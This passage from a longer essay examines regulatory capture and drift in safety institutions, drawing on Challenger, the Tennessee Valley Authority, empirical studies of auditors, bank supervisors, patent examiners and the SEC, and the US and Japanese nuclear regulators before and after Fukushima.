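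Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence, because he had spent part of that time in Antarctica on an American expedition.

A biosafety inspectorate's goals could drift in the same way. Its managers count the checklists inspectors complete because they can't count prevented pandemics. When a laboratory buys a machine that isn't on the checklist, an inspector who stops to investigate it falls behind colleagues who only check the listed items. The checklist may still have been a good idea, since rigid rules also prevent inspectors from selling favours to firms.

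### Partners who change the policy

Philip Selznick described another way that goals drift in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The federal government created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. It faced hostile power companies and local suspicion of Washington, so it promised to work through institutions that people in the valley already trusted. It handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the main farmers' organisation and its more prosperous members.

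Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The colleges gave the Authority political support, and their allies inside it, who disliked public ownership of land, gained a say over its policies. The Authority had first planned to buy wide strips around its reservoirs for conservation and public use, but later bought much less. It also sided with its new partners against other federal farm agencies, some of which were trying to help poorer farmers.

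The outcome resembles capture, but the Authority had invited its partners in. It gave up some of its aims in farming and conservation to protect its electricity programme, and its leaders might reasonably have thought the bargain worthwhile. A new safety body faces a similar choice if it needs to borrow staff and equipment from laboratories or technology firms. The danger is that its staff forget they made a bargain and come to adopt the partners' preferences as their own.

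### Normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on years of research in the records to describe a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers found unexpected damage in the shuttle's booster joints and formally recorded it as a hazard. They ran tests, found reasons to think the joints would still hold, and accepted the damage within certain limits. After the shuttle returned safely, they treated that damage as normal. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the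 last accepted case instead of the original design, and went through the same steps again. Vaughan rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their data were patchy, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. By then, managers had accepted so many risks that the people who wanted to wait had to prove that the joint would fail.

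The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, criticized the reasoning behind those earlier decisions. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand the joint.

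McNollgast recounts a political explanation that begins earlier, Jeffrey Banks's argument that contractors and advocates of human spaceflight grew more powerful as spending on the shuttle rose. In this account, they and Congress pressured NASA into declaring the shuttle operational although its own managers considered it unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. The documents she collected support her account of the seals, but politics may explain why NASA required a justification for delaying a launch but not for going ahead.

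NASA both ran the shuttle and judged its safety, so the case is most informative about operators. A regulator can take the same steps when it grants exemptions. If it lets a plant run for three months with a cracked pipe and nothing happens, six months will be easier to allow next time.

### Guarding a reputation

Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argues that agencies care a great deal about their reputation with various audiences. His main case, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The agency became famous for protecting the public, and Congress soon gave it stronger powers. Such a reputation is a defence against capture, because firms and politicians hesitate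 to attack an agency the public trusts.

An agency's goals can also change as officials learn which mistakes their audiences notice and put their effort into avoiding those. People harmed by a drug can often be identified, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it exists. The FDA therefore had more reason to fear approving too much than approving too little, until AIDS activists in the late 1980s made delay just as visible. The agency then found ways to approve some drugs faster.

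An agency may also refuse work that it could publicly fail at. Gersen notes that the EPA denied having the power to regulate greenhouse gases, and that the FDA for many years denied having the power to regulate tobacco. He suggests that such agencies may value their autonomy more than a broader jurisdiction. Concern for reputation could also explain these denials, but so could an honest reading of the law or pressure from the White House.

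The mistakes that embarrass institutions guarding against extreme risks are mostly small, such as a minor leak, a late permit or a clumsy press statement. A biosafety office that protects its reputation may therefore become excellent at preventing needle injuries but give little thought to a pandemic.

### Thirty quiet years

Long periods without a disaster make all of this worse, because people read more into them than they should. Suppose experts agree that the yearly chance of a certain disaster is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and think the two equally likely. Thirty years then pass without one. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the chance of that happening is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If it is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts the probability of the higher figure at

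0.74 / (0.74 + 0.97) ≈ 43%.

A whole career without a disaster has moved the experts from 50% to 43%.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the yearly risk is 1 in 100 | Average estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.53% |
| 30 | 43% | 0.49% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.36% |
| 243 | 10% | 0.19% |

After 30 years the average estimate of the risk has fallen by about 11%. If spending on prevention fell in proportion to the estimate, it would also be down 11%. A finance ministry that trimmed the budget by 3% a year would have cut it by 60% over the same period.

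Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle programme had flown 24 missions safely before Challenger's last flight. Someone who had initially considered the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% probability after those 24 missions.

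Budgets fall faster than the evidence warrants partly because every cut seems to succeed. If a cut doubles the yearly risk of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, there is still a 98% chance that the following year passes without one, and whoever proposed the cut can then propose another. Rival programmes have results to show every year. Inside the agency, people who remember the last emergency retire, and ambitious staff move to more visible work.

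The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same whatever the agency does. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 only because inspectors are careful, the quiet years are a reason to keep them.

Institutions can learn much faster from near misses than from disasters. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, and the yearly chance of a near miss is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Thirty years without one would reduce the probability that the higher figure is right from 50% to about 5%, enough to justify a substantial cut. But this holds only if staff would have recognised and reported a near miss. At NASA, damaged seals were near misses, but the agency took each safe return as evidence that the joint could withstand the damage.

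### Revising aims without drifting

An institution that never changes its aims can fail just as badly. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use "policy drift" for cases where a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules when circumstances change. Suppose an office must by law license laboratories that hold listed microbes, and researchers then learn to build dangerous ones that are not on the list. The office can follow its instructions perfectly while protecting fewer people every year, even though its founders would want it to change.

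Sometimes an institution changes its goal because it has finished its original task. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. A few years after the Salk vaccine succeeded in 1955, it turned to birth defects. The new aim might look suspicious because it kept the charity's staff employed and its volunteers busy, but the charity announced the change, and donors who disagreed could stop giving.

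The timing of a new standard often shows whether an agency is learning or drifting. An agency that decides in advance how much damage would make it stop, and then stops at that level, is learning. If it sees the damage and then finds a reason to call it acceptable, it is probably drifting, even if each reason looks sound by itself. It therefore helps to compare the latest decision with the original standard, not only with the previous exception.

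The direction of changes also matters. Evidence about a poorly understood danger should occasionally be worse than expected, so an agency that is learning will sometimes tighten a rule, reopen a settled question or give up a programme its staff enjoy. If twenty revisions in a row have made things easier for the agency or the politicians it answers to, chance is unlikely to be the reason. The danger may have been shrinking, but then the agency should have evidence besides the absence of a disaster, such as fewer near misses under a reporting system that has been shown to catch them.

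## Experiments and statistical studies of regulators

Theories of capture suppose that officials or auditors bias their judgements in a firm's favour. Outsiders rarely see this happen because they have only the finished report. Some researchers have therefore measured the same thing a second time. Others have studied cases where rules assign officials to firms at random or on a fixed schedule. Most of this work concerns factories, small banks, patents and accounting fraud, where there are many decisions to count.

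### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The auditor visits once in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

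The system's formal rules are strict. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years and may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator can withdraw an auditor's certificate for an inaccurate report, and it can cut off water and electricity to a plant that submits no audit.

In practice, plants shopped around for auditors. Plants that kept the old system during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory look.

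The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. At 233 of them, picked at random, the researchers made several changes to auditing at once. They assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose lenient ones, and paid them from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

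The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles show what the old system had been producing:

| Share of readings just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Auditor's report | Independent re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
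| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% of particle readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of re-checks exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

Auditors' readings can cluster just below a limit even when nobody has made them up. Plants may clean up only as far as the law requires, or a captured regulator may have set the limit where the plants already were. In both cases the re-checks would show the same cluster. They showed no such cluster, so the auditors had been making numbers up.

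Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures the usual spread among readings). Nearly all of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

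The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The regulator's own files suggest that honest reports changed behaviour only at these plants because the others had little reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

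The trial cannot show which changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but no comparison group received the other changes without it. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because without re-checks an auditor could keep the extra money or hand it back to the client. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the results in Indian government agencies and at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

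### Two supervisors for one bank

Many American banks are chartered by a state instead of the federal government. They answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s the two supervisors have mostly taken turns, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare them. Because a bank on the rotation cannot choose which supervisor comes next, if one consistently gives the same bank worse ratings, the difference comes from the supervisor.

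Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), based on factors such as its capital, loans and management. In examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. On average, ratings worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state examination.

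Banks also held more capital, recorded more bad loans and reported lower profits while a federal supervisor was in charge, but they did not lend less. Some began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal team was due, so the ratings may understate how much stricter federal supervisors were.

Because a difference in toughness does not show which supervisor is right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were lenient by federal standards. A bank whose gap between federal and state ratings was one standard deviation above average was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress afterwards. The researchers concede that this is not proof, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random. They add that the best number of troubled banks is probably above zero, since an economy without any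 may be taking too little risk.

Before the rotation, state and federal supervisors oversaw these banks together. Once they began taking turns, the banks received better ratings and recorded fewer bad loans than similar national banks, which kept the same supervisor. Congress had wanted to spare banks from having two examinations a year, but the change also reduced the tougher supervisor's influence.

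The researchers changed their emphasis on the reasons for leniency between drafts. The 2012 version listed capture by "industry constituents" among the explanations. The 2013 version stressed concern for the local economy, with local unemployment as the strongest predictor, and a shortage of money and trained staff. It found no support for corruption, including favours in return for later jobs. Capture and concern for the local economy can overlap, because a state official who spares a weak bank when local employers need its loans helps both the industry and the voters. Ratings data cannot show which he meant to help.

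State supervisors did not welcome the findings. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent written comments on the draft. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, a critic named Haraf complained of bias, and the article noted that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. Amit Seru, one of the other two, replied that the ratings are confidential and that he could not have done the research without colleagues who had access. His defence is reasonable, but the confidentiality makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat. The sample is also limited, because banks leave the rotation when their rating falls below 2, and most of those that remain are small.

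*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) builds on the finding that state examiners are lenient and uses the rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. When the crisis began, it was close to chance whether a bank was due for a state or a federal visit, so the researchers can separate the effects of strict supervision from those of the bank's condition.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

Economists have two rival hypotheses about officials who hope to work in the industry they oversee. In the collusion model, these officials are lenient in return for a job later. The other hypothesis is that they enforce the rules more strictly, because a tough and expert record impresses employers. Supporters of the second hypothesis conclude that banning officials from taking industry jobs would weaken enforcement.

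The best evidence for favours comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018, working paper revised in 2024) links more than a million patent applications to their examiners and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners can easily do favours for firms that might later hire them, because the applicant's law firm appears by name on their correspondence and the supervisor who must approve each decision usually does little more than sign it. Pay gives them a reason to do so. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

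Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved 60 of every 100 applications from other firms, for example, would approve about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer.

Several findings count against the innocent explanation that good law firms both file strong applications and attract ambitious examiners. The patent office distributes applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners have little chance to pick easy ones. Later inventors cited the patents that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often than other patents, a sign of lower quality. Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, as one would expect if they wanted to please several possible employers. The favouritism was strongest in years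 when firms were hiring.

Another test uses the universities where examiners studied. Examiners who left the patent office tended to find work near their old university, and before leaving they granted more patents to law firms in that area. Examiners who stayed did not. Affection for a familiar city would presumably have influenced both groups, so it probably does not explain the difference. Law firms also could not have affected where an examiner had gone to university years earlier.

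Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same patterns without an explicit deal. They also decline to recommend a ban on later employment. A ban might deter able people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder even if it biases some of their decisions. Their data are not sufficient to determine whether a ban's benefits would outweigh these drawbacks.

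Similar but smaller effects appear in the private agencies that rate companies' debt. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite work by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia showing that analysts gave ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher to companies that later hired them. Elisabeth Kempf found an effect of roughly the same size, but she also found that the analysts who moved were more accurate overall than their colleagues.

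### Lawyers at the stock market regulator

The main evidence for the rival hypothesis comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Its employees often leave for the private sector. Between 2001 and 2010, more than 400 former employees declared that they intended to represent an outside party before the agency, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023).

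In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues examined whether the later jobs of 336 SEC lawyers were related to how hard they had pursued 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reported from an early draft that lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more likely to name chief executives as defendants or to refer cases to the Justice Department. The published version also supports the skill hypothesis overall, though deHaan and colleagues found some signs of favours among lawyers based in Washington.

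Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined how the study measures its two central concepts, the incentive to seek an outside job and the strictness of oversight, both of which are hard to observe. A lawyer who went easy on a company in the hope of a job offer that never came would look like someone with no interest in leaving. The sample consists of cases that the SEC brought, so it omits any investigation that an official dropped to please a future employer, and favours may be most valuable in those investigations.

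Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a related objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. He did not dispute the research findings, but doubted that a single study could track every effect. The group had alleged in *Dangerous Liaisons* that former SEC staff help companies influence the agency's rules, counter its investigations and soften its penalties. Smallberg was right about the limits of the study, though the group's collection of cases cannot show how common such favours are.

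In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive and focused instead on the heads of the agency's divisions. They argue that movement in and out of these posts may expose the agency to cultural bias, according to a literature review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). That would be cultural capture, which a count of enforcement actions by junior lawyers could easily miss. The same review finds that scholars' verdicts on the revolving door vary by agency.

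The patent and SEC results may differ because the future employers gain different things from an official's decisions. A patent law firm benefits immediately when an examiner grants its client's application, and hardly anyone checks the grant. A defence firm that hires a prosecutor wants skills it can sell to future clients, and a prosecutor shows those skills by bringing difficult cases in public. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the SEC finding is not specific to particular defendants. It shows that defence firms hire tough prosecutors, but not that those prosecutors had been tough on the clients of the firms that later hired them.

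### Political money and nuclear inspections

A company can also influence enforcement through political spending, without offering anyone a job. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend money on politics partly to warn regulators that they will fight. Suppose an agency has 10,000 hours a year for legal work. A penalty takes 500 hours if the company appeals to its political allies and 20 hours if it pays. The agency can pursue 20 companies that fight or 500 that pay, so it has good reason to avoid those that fight.

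The agency does not know in advance which companies will fight. A company's heavy political spending is a believable signal that it will, because a company with no intention of fighting would be wasting its money. In Gordon and Hafer's formal model, large donors comply less with the rules than small donors do, but the agency monitors them less. The model also predicts that companies with problems the public can see will cut their political spending.

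Gordon and Hafer tested the model on Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection records for 63 privately operated American reactors. They found strong evidence for the prediction about large donors and more qualified support for the one about visible problems. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to an extreme risk. The influence it describes comes from inspectors learning which companies are difficult to confront. It requires no friendship, shared outlook or favour, and the inspectors' own views may not change.

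The study is observational. Companies that spend heavily on politics may also be larger or have better lawyers, and inspectors may have left them alone for those reasons. Compliance is also hard to measure, since inspectors find fewer violations at plants where they spend less time. Gordon and Hafer's prediction that large donors comply less while facing less monitoring helps with this problem, because reduced inspection alone would make those companies look more compliant.

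Researchers still disagree about whether companies benefit from their political contributions. *Power Play*, a later study of electricity companies and state regulators, describes critics who think contributions buy favourable policy and sceptics who think companies get nothing for them. If Gordon and Hafer are right, donors benefit partly by being inspected less, so a search for new laws that favour donors will miss part of the benefit.

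### Legal and actual independence

Legislators often try to protect an agency by writing its independence into law, with fixed terms for its heads or limits on ministers' power to instruct it. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) tested whether legal protection gives Western European agencies freedom from politicians in practice. They note that the case for independent agencies also requires this freedom to change the agencies' decisions and those decisions to lead to better results, but their study does not test these two steps.

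Researchers cannot observe every contact between ministers and regulators, so Hanretty and Koop used data on the appointment of agencies' chief executives as a proxy for actual independence. If politicians can appoint whomever they want as chief executive, the agency is unlikely to be free of their influence, even if it is independent by law.

Hanretty and Koop found that legal independence is an important influence on actual independence, but that the rule of law and the number of "veto players" (actors who can block a change in the law) also matter, as McNollgast's argument in the previous section would predict. Gilardi and Maggetti's research review, *The independence of regulatory authorities*, similarly treats independence as a matter of degree, which statutes shape but do not fully determine.

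Appointments are a rough measure of an agency's independence from politicians. A chief executive may keep the job under several governments because ministers respect the agency's independence, or because he does what each minister wants. Countries that respect the law may also be more willing to pass statutes that protect agencies' independence, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the statutes. The study also does not test whether agencies that are independent of politicians resist the firms they oversee.

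### What carries over to rare disasters

Agarwal and colleagues could look for harm from lenient supervision because banks get into trouble often enough to count. Suppose instead that 400 reactors operate for 15 years, half under strict inspectors and half under lenient ones, and that leniency doubles each reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The expected number of accidents is 0.3 in the strict group and 0.6 in the lenient one. The most likely result in both groups is no accident, and that record would not show whether leniency had raised the risk.

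Disagreement between inspectors can be detected without an accident. If two teams take turns examining the same laboratory and one always finds more faults, managers know that the result depends on who visits, and they can send a third team to find out why. The finding that taking turns made the tougher supervisor less effective also applies in part to extreme risks, since it is based on ratings and loan records as well as later failures. It suggests adding a second inspector to each visit instead of alternating a strict one with a lenient one.

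Re-checks like those in Gujarat depend on something that a second person can measure a few days later, such as stocks of dangerous microbes, the thickness of a pipe or the state of an alarm. They could not verify an estimate of the probability that an engineered virus would escape and spread, because no instrument can measure it. Duflo and colleagues mention an alternative from economic theory, in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. An inspectorate could alter an inventory record or switch off a sensor whose loss would do no harm. This would show whether auditors look and report honestly, but not whether they would recognise a danger that nobody had thought of.

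Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the client, so they do not depend on a visible outcome. The same conflict of interest arises when a laboratory or an AI company chooses its own safety auditor. But the Gujarat trial never tested these measures without re-checks, so it cannot show that they would be enough where re-checking is impossible. Its results also depended on a regulator known to punish the worst offenders. Where regulators almost never order closures, honest reports may change much less.

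Researchers could test whether safety inspectors favour future employers by comparing an inspector's reports on the plant that later hired him with his reports on other plants. They could do this without waiting for an accident, but they would need many decisions to compare. The patent office research drew on more than a million applications, whereas an office that oversees a few dozen laboratories may never conduct enough inspections to distinguish favouritism from chance.

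The hopeful result from the SEC carries over less easily, because it depends on publicity. Employers can see how tough a prosecutor is in court. If a biosafety office keeps its findings secret, other employers never see an inspector's best work, while the laboratory that benefited from his lenient report knows what he did. Secrecy may therefore make favours a better route to a job than skill, although these studies do not test this.

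Gordon and Hafer studied inspections and compliance, so their result does not depend on accidents having occurred. It suggests that a nuclear regulator can be less watchful with companies that are ready for a political fight, but it cannot show how much more dangerous their reactors became. Hanretty and Koop's finding is the least affected by the rarity of accidents, since they measured appointments rather than policy outcomes. It is also narrow, because freedom from ministers does not by itself protect an agency against information capture or cultural capture.

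## Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

A regulator's independence from politicians matters most when those politicians want the industry it oversees to grow. The United States and Japan each began with one organisation that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The United States separated the two jobs in 1975 and Japan in 2012. Since 2025 the American government has brought them closer together again, and people disagree about whether it is undermining a safety regulator or correcting one that had become too cautious.

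### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to help the new industry grow and to license reactors and make sure they were safe. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Congress chose a commission so that several technical experts could make licensing decisions independently of the industry. But it gave them little guidance. In 1968 a federal appeals judge described the scheme as "virtually unique" in how much it left to the agency.

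By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the AEC of putting growth before safety. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the agency had failed to examine the environmental effects of new plants as the law required. At hearings that began the next year, engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations it used to show that emergency cooling would work. Campaigners hoped a separate regulator would be stricter, while President Nixon, who faced an oil embargo from late 1973, hoped it would issue licences faster.

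Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

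Much of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept their old habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new agency, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Gordon and Hafer's evidence that inspectors watched large political donors less closely also concerns the NRC and dates from long after the law separated regulation from promotion.

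### NISA and the Fukushima accident

Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power together for another 37 years. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, its governments promoted nuclear power for energy security and left regulation to the same bureaucracy. From 2001 the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines.

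On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cores of three reactors overheated and melted, and the government ordered almost 147,000 people to leave the area.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, responded by creating the first independent commission in its history. In six months, the ten members and their staff held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. They could also call on the Diet's investigative powers to obtain documents. Their findings appear in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

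According to the commission, NISA told the operators that they did not have to consider a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside supply of electricity and its emergency generators, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write a report explaining why they did not have to consider one. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence, after NISA failed to answer several requests for it. Any regulator may have to rely on a firm's analysis, but NISA had already made its decision and wanted the firms to justify it.

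NISA was equally undemanding about earthquakes. After the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to check their plants against the new standard. TEPCO found that Fukushima Daiichi needed many reinforcements. The official deadline for the checks was June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone them until January 2016, and NISA did not insist on the original date. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had added no reinforcements to the three reactors that melted.

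NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut all its power, but NISA required no defences against one. It published nothing about its assessments and kept no record of them, so outsiders had no chance to object.

The commission found that TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt its reactors' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO and the other operators worked through their lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to delay or dilute regulation. The regulators had their own motive to avoid stricter rules, which would have cast doubt on their years of public assurances that nuclear plants were safe. The Nuclear Safety Commission hesitated to adopt international standards for emergency planning because it feared alarming residents.

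The commission called this regulatory capture and blamed the regulators' lack of expertise. Lack of expertise explains some of what happened, such as NISA accepting an engineering society's method for estimating tsunami heights without checking it, although the power companies had been improperly involved in producing it. But an official doesn't need expertise to notice that a deadline has passed, or to see that a company shouldn't be asked to justify a decision in its favour. NISA's place inside METI and its past assurances better explain those failures.

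The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the commission documented the operators' deliberate, repeated efforts to weaken regulation. It is less clear how much those efforts changed the outcome, since METI wanted the reactors to keep running anyway.

In a preface, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster to Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience". He thought other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. But critics had accused the AEC of similar failings in the United States, which has a very different culture. This suggests that the combination of duties mattered more than national character.

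### Where the other inquiries differ

Three other groups investigated the accident: one appointed by the Cabinet, one organised by private citizens, and one inside TEPCO. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares their work with the Diet commission's.

| Inquiry | People interviewed | Access to evidence | Explanation for poor preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Almost 800 | No legal power to compel cooperation; closed hearings | Regulators lacked staff, technical knowledge and authority |
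| Diet | Almost 1,200 | Legal power to obtain documents; mostly open hearings | Regulators, government and operators colluded |
| Private | More than 300 | TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | A "safety myth" had grown since the 1950s; regulators had far fewer resources than utilities |
| TEPCO | About 600, all employees | Company documents | Nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami |

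The opposition Liberal Democratic Party pushed for the Diet inquiry partly because it feared that the Cabinet's investigators would blame the nuclear policies of its own past governments. The investigators said little about the close ties between officials and utilities, but they recommended separating the regulator from the promotion of nuclear power.

The private group looked further back in history and found that civil servants tended to be generalists, so the regulators struggled to build up technical knowledge. It also found that NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had no clear division of work, and that senior TEPCO managers had dismissed as "academic" a 2006 simulation of a larger tsunami by one of the company's departments. But a later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) described the private inquiry as an investigation of the crisis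 more than of the accident. The inquiry is therefore stronger on the emergency response than on the regulators' earlier decisions.

TEPCO pointed out that its safety measures had passed every government inspection, but this is stronger evidence that NISA's inspections were inadequate than that TEPCO's measures were sound. After a public outcry, the company withdrew many of its claims in late 2012 and early 2013.

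The inquiries also disagreed about whether the earthquake had damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived. Only the Diet commission considered this a serious possibility. If the other three were right, the missing earthquake reinforcements are good evidence of weak regulation but did not cause the meltdowns. The failures that contributed to the meltdowns would then be the lack of tsunami defences and of preparation for a blackout.

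### Japan's regulator since 2012

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside METI. The Diet commission had asked for a regulator independent of promoters, operators and politicians. It also wanted published minutes of their meetings and a strict rule against regulators returning to the organisations they had come from. In 2013, Lukner and Sakaki doubted that officials had begun to put the public before the utilities.

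The NRA has since shown that it is willing to block a restart. In 2024 it rejected one for the first time, at Japan Atomic Power's Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. By January 2026 operators had restarted only 14 of the 33 usable reactors, according to Kim's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*. This caution is expensive for a country that imports most of its fuel. Chubu Electric Power estimated that restarting its Hamaoka plant, on a coast where scientists expect a very large earthquake, would save it about 260 billion yen a year.

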